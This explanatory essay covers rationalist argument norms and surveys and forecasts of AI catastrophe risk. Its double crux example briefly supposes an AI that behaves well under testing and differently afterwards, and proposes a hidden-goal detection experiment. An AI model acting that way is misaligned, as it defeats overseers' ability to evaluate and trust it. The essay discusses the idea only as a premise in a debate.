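Carlsmith and Soares could go through their disagreement one premise at a time because they shared habits of argument. Members of the rationalist and effective altruist communities have tried to write such habits down as rules.

Two of the lists date from early 2023. Duncan Sabien, a former instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, wrote *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute liked it but had a different idea of the basics, so he wrote *Elements of Rationalist Discourse*. Both lists are personal proposals. Some readers worried that newcomers would take Sabien's for official policy. In April 2023, someone was still asking in another LessWrong post whether the forum should have an official list of norms.

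### The written norms

**Stating a credence.** Sabien asks people to say roughly how confident they are, preferably with a number. Instead of "That'll never happen", a speaker might say that the outcome feels less than 10% likely, and admit that the number is more or less made up. People who don't want to give a number can call the belief tentative or say where they got it. People can agree on a phrase but mean very different probabilities by it. In the 1950s, Sherman Kent of the CIA found that analysts who had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report had meant anything from 20% to 80%.

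Alexander (2013), in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, defends probability estimates against the usual complaint that they are invented, though he admits that they often are. He describes a student at a CFAR class who refused to say how likely a computer was to break down in a given month, because any figure would be made up. Alexander replies that people who hear an invented 5% still learn that a breakdown is unlikely. Even if the true figure is 20%, they know more than if the student had said nothing.

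He also argues that arithmetic with invented numbers often beats intuition. In a well-known puzzle, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. Most doctors guess that a woman with a positive result has about an 80% chance of having cancer, but the right answer is 7.8%. A doctor who had forgotten the 1% and guessed 2% would calculate 14.5%, which is much closer than the intuitive answer.

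The puzzle makes the method look better than it is, because the doctor knows how accurate the test is and has to guess only one number, while every input to a p(doom) is a guess. Readers of Alexander's essay also objected that a listener who hears "5%" may assume the speaker looked it up, and that anyone who invents a number should show how much the conclusion changes when the number does.

**Marking how sure you are.** Many forum posts open with a line headed "epistemic status", in which the writer says how much study lies behind the credences in the post and how far readers should rely on it. King's post against p(doom) begins, "Complete speculation, somewhat informed by copious arguing about the subject on Twitter." The tone of a post doesn't always match its label. Despite calling the post speculation, King goes on to tell everyone worried about AI to stop using the term "p(doom)" entirely.

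One rule is to say what would change your mind. Sabien wants people to make claims that could be shown to be false. He suggests asking a speaker what we would expect to see if the claim were wrong, or asking for three predictions about the next month. He doesn't object to vague intuitions as long as people label them as such. Bensinger adds that people should reward those who bet on their beliefs or register predictions in advance.

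Bensinger recommends paraphrasing an opponent's view and asking whether the opponent accepts the paraphrase. The strictest version is the Ideological Turing Test, which a person passes by explaining a view so well that its supporters take them for one of their own. Someone with a p(doom) of 2% would pass if their explanation of why catastrophe is the default led Soares to think they agreed with him. Sabien warns against a common way of failing, in which a listener hears "the risk is 20%", assumes the speaker wants to ban AI research, and attacks the ban. The listener should say that they are inferring the speaker's support for a ban.

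These communities encourage people to revise their estimates in public. Sabien asks people to let others retract and redraft what they said, because if critics hold everyone to their first attempt, nobody has a reason to correct it. Bensinger asks people to reward a change of mind more than comes naturally. Two examples of such revisions are Carlsmith's dated notes on his report and the post whose writer went from 3.38% to 17.42%.

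Well-known examples like these don't show how often ordinary users follow the norms. Sabien compiled his list by choosing a dozen writers he admired, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and noting what made them stand out. He didn't count, but he thinks they do these things 2 to 10 times as often as the median LessWrong user. If he's right, the list describes those writers much better than it describes typical users.

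Some members doubt that the lists are much use. One reviewer of Bensinger's list thought several items were too obvious to help anyone. The reviewer also disputed Bensinger's advice never to treat arguments as soldiers, because having two people each argue one side can be a good way to find the truth. *“Rationalist Discourse” Is Like “Physicist Motors”* contains a more basic objection. Every motor obeys the laws of physics, so nobody speaks of "physicist motors" as a special kind. Likewise, any conversation that gets closer to the truth does so within the laws of probability, whatever its style.

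### Double crux

CFAR also teaches two people who disagree to look for a "double crux". A crux is a belief that would change a person's view on the main question if it turned out to be false. CFAR defines a double crux as a statement that the two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. If they disagree about school uniforms, the double crux might be the claim that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes.

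Sabien's *Double Crux* sets out the five steps of the procedure. Suppose Ruth thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is 2% and Omar thinks it is 40%.

1. They find a disagreement. They don't have to hold opposite beliefs, because different levels of confidence are enough.
2. They define their terms. Both turn out to mean extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2070. If Omar had been thinking of any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, some of the gap might have disappeared at this point.
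3. They look for a double crux. Each first makes a list alone, to avoid being influenced by the other. Ruth writes that companies will discover dangerous goals during testing and fix them. Omar writes that a capable system will behave well while people are testing it and differently afterwards. Both lists depend on whether testing reliably reveals dangerous goals in systems more capable than people. Ruth is 98% sure that it will, and Omar gives it 20%.
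4. They check that the answer really matters to them by imagining that they are wrong. Ruth decides that without reliable testing she would put the risk at 50%. Omar decides that with it he would say 1%. Each accepts the other's figure.
5. They repeat the process until they reach something they can check. "Reliably" is still vague, so they settle on an experiment in which one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and another team has a week to find it.

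After the fourth step, Ruth and Omar disagree only about how likely testing is to work. Ruth's estimate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 2%, and Omar's is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 50%, or about 40%. Sabien would already count this as a success, because the two now agree on the risk if testing works (1%) and if it doesn't (50%).

The experiment probably won't settle their disagreement. Suppose both think the second team has an 80% chance of finding the goal if testing is reliable in general, and a 20% chance if it is not. If the team succeeds, Omar's estimate of the risk falls to about 25% and Ruth's to 1.2%. If it fails, his rises to 47% and hers to 4.7%. They would need several more results pointing the same way before their estimates were close.

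The example is also unusually simple, because a single belief explains the whole gap. Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, doubts that the method adds anything to the open-mindedness it requires, and thinks good philosophers do better with other approaches. One of his reasons is that most beliefs rest on many considerations, each making the belief somewhat more likely.

In odds, Ruth's 2% is 1 to 49 and Omar's 40% is 2 to 3, which is about 33 times higher. Five separate considerations could explain the gap if Omar thinks each is twice as strong as Ruth does, since 2⁵ is 32. If Omar convinced her about one of them, she would move only from 2% to about 4%. None of the five is a crux, but two people told to look for a crux may pick one of them anyway and neglect the rest. CFAR recognises this problem and advises people in this position to say so and carry on as best they can.

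A reader of Sabien's chapter reported another difficulty, from a discussion with several rationalists who practise double crux. The participants searched their own beliefs for a crux when they should have been studying the subject. The reader compared the discussion to people who know no medicine debating whether a surgeon is cutting correctly. Ruth and Omar could waste an afternoon in the same way if neither knows what researchers have already learned about testing AI systems.

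There is little evidence on how well double crux works. In a chapter with the epistemic status "Preliminary/tentative", Sabien acknowledges that nobody had formally studied the technique. At one workshop, CFAR staff taught it to half the participants and gave the other half a general lesson on how truth-seeking conversations go wrong. The double crux group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements, but the test was informal and CFAR had an obvious interest in the result. FRI's debates between sceptical and concerned forecasters tested more carefully whether structured argument changes people's estimates.

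### Aumann's agreement theorem

Sabien gives a theorem as one of the ideas behind double crux. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then their posteriors are equal. A prior is the probability a person starts with, and a posterior is the probability after they have taken their own information into account. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

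Common knowledge is a much stronger condition than it sounds, as a version of Aumann's own example shows. Somebody draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ruth and Omar each estimate the probability that it is either the 1 or the 4. Ruth learns only whether the card is from the low pair (1 and 2) or the high pair (3 and 4), and Omar learns only whether it is the 4. Suppose the card is the 1. Ruth then knows that it is from the low pair and says 1/2, while Omar knows that it is not the 4 and says 1/3.

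Each can work out the other's probability. Ruth knows that Omar has ruled out only the 4, and Omar knows that each pair contains one winning card. But Omar can't rule out the 3. If the card were the 3, Ruth would know only that it was from the high pair, so she couldn't tell whether Omar's probability was 1/3 or he was certain that the card was the 4. Their probabilities are therefore not common knowledge, and they can differ.

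The difference disappears once they announce their probabilities in turn. When Omar says 1/3, Ruth learns nothing new and still says 1/2. If her card had been from the high pair, his answer would have shown her that it was the 3, and she would now say 0. Because she says 1/2 instead, Omar can rule out the 3, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

The proof is short. If Ruth's probability is common knowledge, there is a set of possibilities that she and Omar both publicly know to include the truth, and Ruth would give the same probability whatever she had learned within that set. Her probability must therefore equal the event's probability over the whole set. The same is true of Omar's. Since they share a prior, the event has only one probability over that set, so their probabilities must match.

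This is awkward for people who call themselves Bayesians, publish their numbers and go on disagreeing for years. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson point out in an extract on Econlib that a person's opinion sums up everything they know. If Omar is honest, reasons well and started from the same prior as Ruth, she should infer from his 40% that he has seen evidence she has not. If she hears his estimate and stays at 2%, she is implying that he started from a different prior, reasons badly or doesn't mean what he says.

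In disputes over AI risk, the assumptions of Aumann's agreement theorem mostly fail. People don't obviously share a prior, partly because they haven't agreed on a reference class to base one on. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people should differ only because they have different information. Aumann accepted that lasting disagreement between people who respect each other might count against this view, but he didn't think it was conclusive, because each might suspect the other of systematic bias in reasoning.

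Most of the arguments about AI risk are public, so private information can explain only some of the disagreement. Carlsmith and Soares had read each other's reasoning, and their estimates were still far apart. Employees of AI companies know things about unreleased systems that outsiders don't, which may explain some disagreements between insiders and outsiders, but not those among insiders.

Publishing a number also doesn't make someone's posterior common knowledge. Readers often don't know which outcome or deadline the number refers to, and the person may not have a stable posterior. Christiano said his own answer could change from one day to the next.

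Even people who share a prior can disagree. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman identifies four assumptions that the proof needs but the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update by Bayes's rule, that both update only on truths, and that whenever either knows something, they know that they know it. He constructs cases in which people meet all four conditions, but one is not common knowledge, and they publicly hold different probabilities. He also cites scientists who have debated for decades, and jurors at the end of a long trial, as people who can disagree openly without being irrational.

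### Whether to defer

Forum writers call the case for moving towards other people's estimates "the modesty argument", after a post listed on the LessWrong Wiki's page *Aumann's agreement theorem*. The argument is that if people about as well informed as you disagree with you, one of you has made a mistake, and it may be you. This doesn't require the whole theorem.

How far someone should move toward another person's estimate depends on the evidence behind it. In Aumann's example, a coin could have any bias. Someone who has seen one toss, a head, and someone who has seen three heads in four tosses should both give a probability of 2/3 to heads on the next toss. The second person's estimate deserves more weight because it rests on more evidence, but the number is the same. Stating an epistemic status helps readers tell the two estimates apart, though listing the reasons for an estimate helps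 more.

Deferring also makes people seem to agree much more than they do. Suppose four people have independent impressions of 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, which average about 14%. If each of them moves halfway to the average before speaking, they will report roughly 8%, 10%, 12% and 27%. The average is the same, but the highest number is now about 3 times the lowest instead of 20 times. A listener who treats the four reports as independent and adjusts towards them will count the same evidence twice.

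It helps to publish both an independent impression and an estimate adjusted for other people's views, as Hinton did. The independent impression shows others what the speaker's own reasoning adds, while the adjusted estimate is the better guide to how the speaker should act.

Some people defer only partly to specialists. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum reported finding the arguments of highly worried AI specialists persuasive, but lowering the resulting estimate to about 5% because of doubts about the specialists' social environment. The contributor worried that specialists might exaggerate if they expected listeners to discount their claims. Another reader agreed that this incentive existed but saw no sign that anyone was acting on it. A third suspected that 5% had become a way of saying "can't rule it out", and asked why hardly anybody says 0.1%.

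### Identity and selection

All these rules assume that the numbers people give reflect their beliefs. King's complaint that people use a high p(doom) as a badge of membership is therefore serious, because a number used that way carries little information about AI. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* he adds that the term helps opponents to treat "doomers" as a single group and dismiss them all when one makes a bad argument. His evidence is slight, and includes a Twitter joke, which he could not find again, that people whose p(doom) is too low can now be barred from the "cuddle pile" at effective altruist gatherings.

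One of King's readers replied that the belief itself sets people apart far more than the term does, so dropping the term would change little. King disagreed, because he thinks most people react to familiar phrases more than to ideas. He gave the example of people who reject the label "effective altruist" but still try to give to effective charities.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere worries about a different problem, one that would remain even if everyone reported their beliefs honestly. He argues that people have put much more effort into finding and spreading arguments for catastrophe than into finding arguments against it, and that no comparable community works on the other side. If each argument doubles the odds, hearing five more arguments for catastrophe than against it would raise someone's estimate from 2% to nearly 40%. He thinks that estimates of 70% or 80% for a catastrophe within our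 lifetimes are probably wrong. He also noticed that people often become more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, and he felt pressure in his own circle to accept that Soares had discredited Carlsmith's method.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument from outside the community. They say that one of the main reasons people become AI researchers is the belief that AI can change the world, and that colleagues then constantly reinforce this belief. Someone convinced that a technology is enormously powerful will easily believe it could be enormously destructive. On this view, selection affects experts' estimates before they hear any specific argument about doom.

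Defenders of high estimates reply that plenty of people have looked for arguments against AI risk, though often only well enough to win a casual conversation or write a newspaper column. They add that the debate has gone on long enough that neither side is likely to have missed a major argument, and that an imbalance in effort matters less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. They also say that people who move to the Bay Area may become more worried because they finally have time and colleagues to think through an idea that sounds like science fiction. In most other places, they argue, social pressure leads people to dismiss the idea.

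Selection affects sceptics too. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who read the arguments about AI risk, 50 come away with an estimate of 1%, 30 with 5% and 20 with 40%, for an average of 10%. More worried people are more likely to go into AI safety, so 1 of the 50 least worried does, along with 3 of the middle group and 10 of the most worried. The 14 people in the field now have an average estimate of about 30%, and the 86 outside it average about 7%, though nobody has changed their mind.

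A survey of the field would therefore overstate how worried the original readers were, and a survey of everyone else would understate it. All 100 people may have misjudged the arguments in the same direction, so neither survey's average nor the original 10% is a reliable measure of the risk. How much to correct for selection depends on how strongly worry influences people's choice of career, and in the real case nobody has a list of the original readers.

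## What do surveys and forecasting panels report?

Researchers can't survey everyone who has read the arguments about AI risk, so they choose a group they can reach and count the answers of those who reply. Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times since 2016, questioning researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Since 2025, FRI has regularly put new questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), made up of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In February 2026, leading figures in AI safety answered a survey connected with the Summit on Existential Security. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the psychologist Julian Kauk put ESPAI's main question to AI models instead of people.

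| Survey | Who answered | When | Outcome | By when | Median | Mean or spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | Human extinction, or disempowerment that is similarly permanent and severe | No date | 5% | Mean 16.2%; middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% |
| ESPAI 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers, across three wordings | December 2024 | The same | No date in the main wording | 10% | Mean 18.2%; 26% of respondents gave 25% or more |
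| Summit on Existential Security | 59 leading figures in AI safety | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% | Mean 34% |
| LEAP, ninth wave | AI experts on the panel | May to June 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | – |
| Kauk | 241 AI models | November 2026 | The same as ESPAI | No date | 10% | Mean 10.2%; middle 90% from 3.5% to 15.8% |

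The rows measure different things, so their medians can't be used to rank who is most worried. Three of the rows contain a 10%. ESPAI's 10% covers all future time and includes futures in which nobody dies but humans permanently lose control, while LEAP's covers only this century, assumes rapid progress and counts only deaths. Mara, the imaginary person who expects people to survive under the rule of machines, would use the same beliefs to answer 20% to ESPAI's question and about 7% to LEAP's.

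### AI researchers

For each ESPAI, AI Impacts tries to contact everyone who has recently published at certain AI venues. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal. The number of respondents rose from 352 in 2016 to 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

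Each respondent gets a random selection of the questions, which keeps the survey short. One of the two questions about catastrophe asks about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents give a probability to each of five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", for which the example is human extinction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5% for the worst outcome in the 2016 survey. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports the same median for 2023, with a mean of 9%.

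In the other question, near the end of the survey, respondents give the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The figures in the table come from this question. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents this wording or one of two variants. In 2023 the mean was more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. About one in twenty gave more than 70%.

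AI Impacts collected the next set of answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. The median on the main question rose from 5% to 10%.

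The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points, from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median can jump because people tend to answer in round numbers. Suppose 51 out of 100 researchers say 5% and the other 49 say 10%, so the median is 5%. If two of the 51 switch to 10%, the median becomes 10%, though the other 98 answers are unchanged. The real answers were also near the point where the median changes to 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents in 2023 gave at least 10%, depending on the question. In December 2024 the share was 51%, with the three wordings combined.

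The respondents also differ between surveys, so a change in the results may come partly from who replied. The change is at least consistent with their forecasts of AI progress. In 2023 they collectively gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being possible by 2047, and a year later that date had moved to 2042.

The spread of answers matters as much as the median. In the 2024 survey, 49% of respondents put the risk below 10%, while 26% put it at 25% or more. Few are willing to call the risk zero or close to certain, and that range excludes the confident predictions at both ends of the public debate. But an outsider cannot use the answers to decide whether to believe 2% or 30%. The commentator Richard Hanania goes a little too far when he concludes from this spread that outsiders cannot defer to the experts because the experts do not agree on anything.

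A respondent who gives 10% may still worry more about other things. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In another survey, which Portfolio also describes, 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think a risk deserves substantial concern and still worry more about something else.

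Concern about catastrophe does not necessarily mean wanting AI progress to slow down. When asked which speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of the 2024 respondents chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Respondents agreed much more about safety research, with 72% wanting society to give it higher priority.

Some researchers object to the extinction question. Tim van Erven, who studies machine learning at the University of Amsterdam, took part in ESPAI and later regretted it. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that the survey encourages baseless speculation because it asks about extinction without specifying a mechanism, the AI's capabilities or a timescale. He also thinks talk of extinction distracts from more urgent problems. Grace answered that at least one survey should find out whether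 most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

Van Erven's complaint about vagueness applies directly to the number. A respondent who imagines a slightly better chatbot and one who imagines a machine that can run a war are answering different questions, but their percentages don't show the difference. Grace defends the survey as evidence against the claim, made for years, that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. The survey refutes that claim whether the true median is 3% or 15%. She regards the figures as rough estimates rather than reliable forecasts. Grace and colleagues also note that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting.

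### The people who don't reply

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take its survey, and about 90% did not in 2024. Critics suspect that researchers who are worried about AI are more willing to spend 15 minutes answering questions about its future. If all the 2023 nonrespondents thought the risk was zero, the median for everyone contacted would be zero.

Surveying thousands of people reduces random error but not the error from non-response. A random sample of 200 already measures a share of around half to within about 7 percentage points, which is accurate enough for a question like this. One reader of AI Impacts' summary on the Effective Altruism Forum therefore suggested surveying fewer people and paying them more.

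Grace replied to this and other criticisms in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She first disputes that the response rate is low. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but its results suggest a rate of only about 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited. A rival survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a rate of 4%. AI Impacts therefore did about as well as others do, but the people who replied may still differ from those who didn't.

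Her better arguments are about how a bias towards worried people could arise. The invitation describes the topic as "the future of AI progress" and mentions no risks, so most people cannot base their decision to take part on the extinction questions. People who open the survey can look at three pages before having to answer anything, and the third page is the first to mention extinction, but only around 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering one. Of those who answer at least one, 95% reach the last page.

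Dropout would make little difference to the median, even in the worst case. Grace supposes that the 5% who left early were the least worried people, and that the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the final extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

The same figure helps in estimating the effect of a larger problem, the people who never opened the survey. Grace mentions a tiny, informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions. In 2023 that would have been 8.5% of everyone contacted. If they all thought the risk was zero, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the true median would again fall at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

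The 2024 median is less robust. Correcting for a similar boycott would also move it to about the 45th percentile of responses, but 49% of respondents that year gave less than 10%. The corrected median would therefore be below 10%, and might well be 5% again. So the claim that the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5% or more is better supported than the claim that the figure has doubled.

Grace's strongest evidence that activists in the sample did not produce the survey's median of 5% is a comparison among respondents. In 2023, AI Impacts asked them how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% called the subject a particular interest, which puts a rough upper limit on the share who work in AI safety. Those who had thought about it a little or very little also gave a median of 5%.

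The comparison does not rule out response bias, however, because the people who had hardly thought about the subject also chose to take the survey. AI researchers who enjoy answering questions about the future may worry more than those who delete the invitation, even if neither group has thought much about AI risk. AI Impacts has mostly demographic information about non-respondents. Women were only about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average invitee, and those who replied expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but women were only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk, so their underrepresentation lowers the overall estimate.

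Portfolio notes that researchers at the companies building the most advanced AI probably have too little weight in the survey, because in recent years those companies have published less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. Respondents also gave their answers in December 2024, more than 18 months before the results appeared and long before the public alarm of September 2026.

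### AI safety specialists and other worried groups

The 59 people in the February 2026 survey are leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. Their median of 25% is two and a half times that of the AI researchers, even though they were asked only about the period up to 2100. The later date of their survey may explain part of the gap. Selection probably explains more, since worried people are more likely to go into AI safety, but the survey cannot separate this effect from that of specialists' knowledge. The published figures also omit anyone who did not consent to the release of their answers, and it is unclear whether this raises or lowers the median.

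Who chooses to respond can strongly affect a survey's results, even when expertise plays little part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from ESPAI before the event began. Their mean was 50.5%, and their median fell in the range from 40% to 60%. The wording differed slightly from ESPAI's, since the organisers had added a remark about "unimpeded" AI development and offered ranges instead of a blank space. The audience also answered more than two years after the 2023 researchers. Even apart from these differences, the audience had chosen to attend, so its median doesn't show that the researchers' 5% was ten times too low.

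In 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out whether knowledge of AI safety goes together with concern. He asked whether they knew certain terms from the field and how far they agreed with various arguments. Of the experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that power helps with almost any goal, which Carlsmith's report relies on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such terms. Field took this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better.

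The obvious reading is that experts become concerned once they understand the arguments. Three others fit the data equally well:

- Concern may come first. An expert who already fears AI will read more about the danger and pick up the vocabulary.
- Both may come from a person's surroundings. Someone whose colleagues talk about AI risk every day will learn the terms and probably also absorb some of the worry.
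- Researchers who find the arguments weak at first sight may stop reading, as most people do with subjects they consider mistaken. A survey of astrologers and astronomers would find that those who know the most astrological terms are the most likely to believe in astrology.

ESPAI is slight evidence against the idea that thinking about AI risk reliably raises people's estimates. Respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of AI did not give a lower median than the whole group. The comparison is rough, because thinking about those effects is not the same as knowing the terms, and because respondents tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can hide a moderate difference. A proper test would teach the concepts to a random half of a group of experts and then ask everyone for an estimate.

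### A panel that answers repeatedly

FRI designed LEAP to avoid some of these difficulties. It surveys the same people repeatedly, so researchers can see whether individuals change their minds, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out in a review of forecasting methods. Members still have to agree to join, so selection bias remains, but it changes little between surveys as long as few members leave.

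The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered major harms from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results. A catastrophe here means the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period, or more than 800 million people at today's population.

Members gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe were as follows.

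| By | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Forecasters put the risk five times as high under rapid progress for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. In their written comments, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the threshold of 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into action, a possibility that Carlsmith and Soares also disagree about.

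Even in the scenario where AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gave a 90% chance that no such catastrophe would happen by 2100. The experts put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by then at 15% in this scenario, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow-progress scenario, AI's share fell to roughly 30%. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it will soon play a part in almost every path to disaster, including wars and pandemics. Those who gave it a smaller share thought the other dangers were serious enough without AI.

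Combining the slow and rapid forecasts into a single probability requires knowing how likely each kind of progress is. *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier report from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), originally gave rapid progress a 23% chance. FRI corrected the report after readers noticed that the panel had answered a different question. The 23% was the experts' average estimate of the share of the panel that would say in 2030 that events most resembled the rapid scenario.

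An expert who thinks clearly rapid progress is almost impossible, but is sure that progress will be ambiguous and that about 23% of the panel will call it rapid, would answer 23%. An expert who sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that every member will recognise it as rapid would give the same answer. Multiplying 23% by the 10% in the table would therefore produce a number with no clear meaning.

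All three groups also forecast smaller harms, estimating the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The superforecasters were the most pessimistic group on this question, although in FRI's 2022 tournament they had given much lower probabilities of extinction from AI than the domain experts had. These forecasts are compatible, since an event can cause this much harm without threatening human survival. Forecasters most often named critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks as the likely causes, followed by military systems.

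Experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035, and a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying these odds by the 62% gives an overall probability of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. These figures are rough because the medians being multiplied may belong to different people.

In late 2025, researchers at MIT asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk from AI. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasoning and then revise their estimates. The experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). By contrast, LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by the same year at 1%, even with rapid progress.

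Most of that difference comes from the definition of "catastrophe". For the MIT panel, it meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A series of frauds could qualify if losses exceeded $100 billion, even if nobody died. The closest comparison in LEAP is therefore the smaller event, which has an implied probability of 16% by 2031.

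Some disagreement may remain even then. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance that at least one would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 would be above 85%, because 0.9 to the 18th power is about 0.15. The risks are far from independent, since a single cyberattack could belong under several headings, so the combined figure must be lower. But the MIT experts also counted slow harms such as growing inequality, which LEAP's question about a single event leaves out. The published figures are not enough to determine how much of the gap would disappear if both panels answered the same question.

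LEAP's other questions in the ninth wave have clearer tests:

- **Cybercrime.** The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.
- **Authoritarian government.** If progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.
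- **Restrictions on AI.** Experts and superforecasters give a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This nearly resolved the question about restrictions, but FRI did not count it because the question concerned the initial release, and Anthropic had already released both models. A forecaster who had expected governments to start intervening gets no credit for the suspension, even though it fits that expectation.

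### AI models as respondents

Kauk gave ESPAI's main question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. He wanted the models' own answers, whereas some researchers use models as stand-ins for human survey respondents because they can answer any number of questions at little cost. Each model had to state a probability, a range it was 90% confident contained the right figure, the most likely cause of the catastrophe and a short explanation. He asked each model five times at every level of reasoning it offered, without web access, and averaged the results.

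The models' estimates varied far less than people's do. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of them ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The middle 90% of the AI researchers' estimates in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation of the human estimates was five times as large. When given four possible causes to choose from, the models chose a loss of control over AI in 88% of their answers and competition between companies or countries in 10%.

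Agreement between language models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because developers train them on much of the same text. That text includes articles about p(doom) and reports of ESPAI itself. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Kauk thinks the answers are probably an average of what humans have written, modified by the training that developers use to shape a model's behaviour.

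If the models are repeating published estimates, their answers more likely come from a mixture of sources than from a single survey. The 2023 ESPAI had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on this question. The 2024 median was 10%, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026, and half the models came out before March 2026. Hinton's 10–20% and other well-known estimates near 10% appear in many articles, and a model that has learned to sound moderate would be unlikely to answer 0% or 90%.

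Two of the results are harder to explain as a simple average of human opinion. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. With longer reasoning, models gave nearly the same best estimate, but the top of their range rose by about 2.7 percentage points. Kauk considers whether models' answers are beginning to reflect information about their own abilities. Earlier experiments found that language models can predict, to some extent, which questions they will answer correctly.

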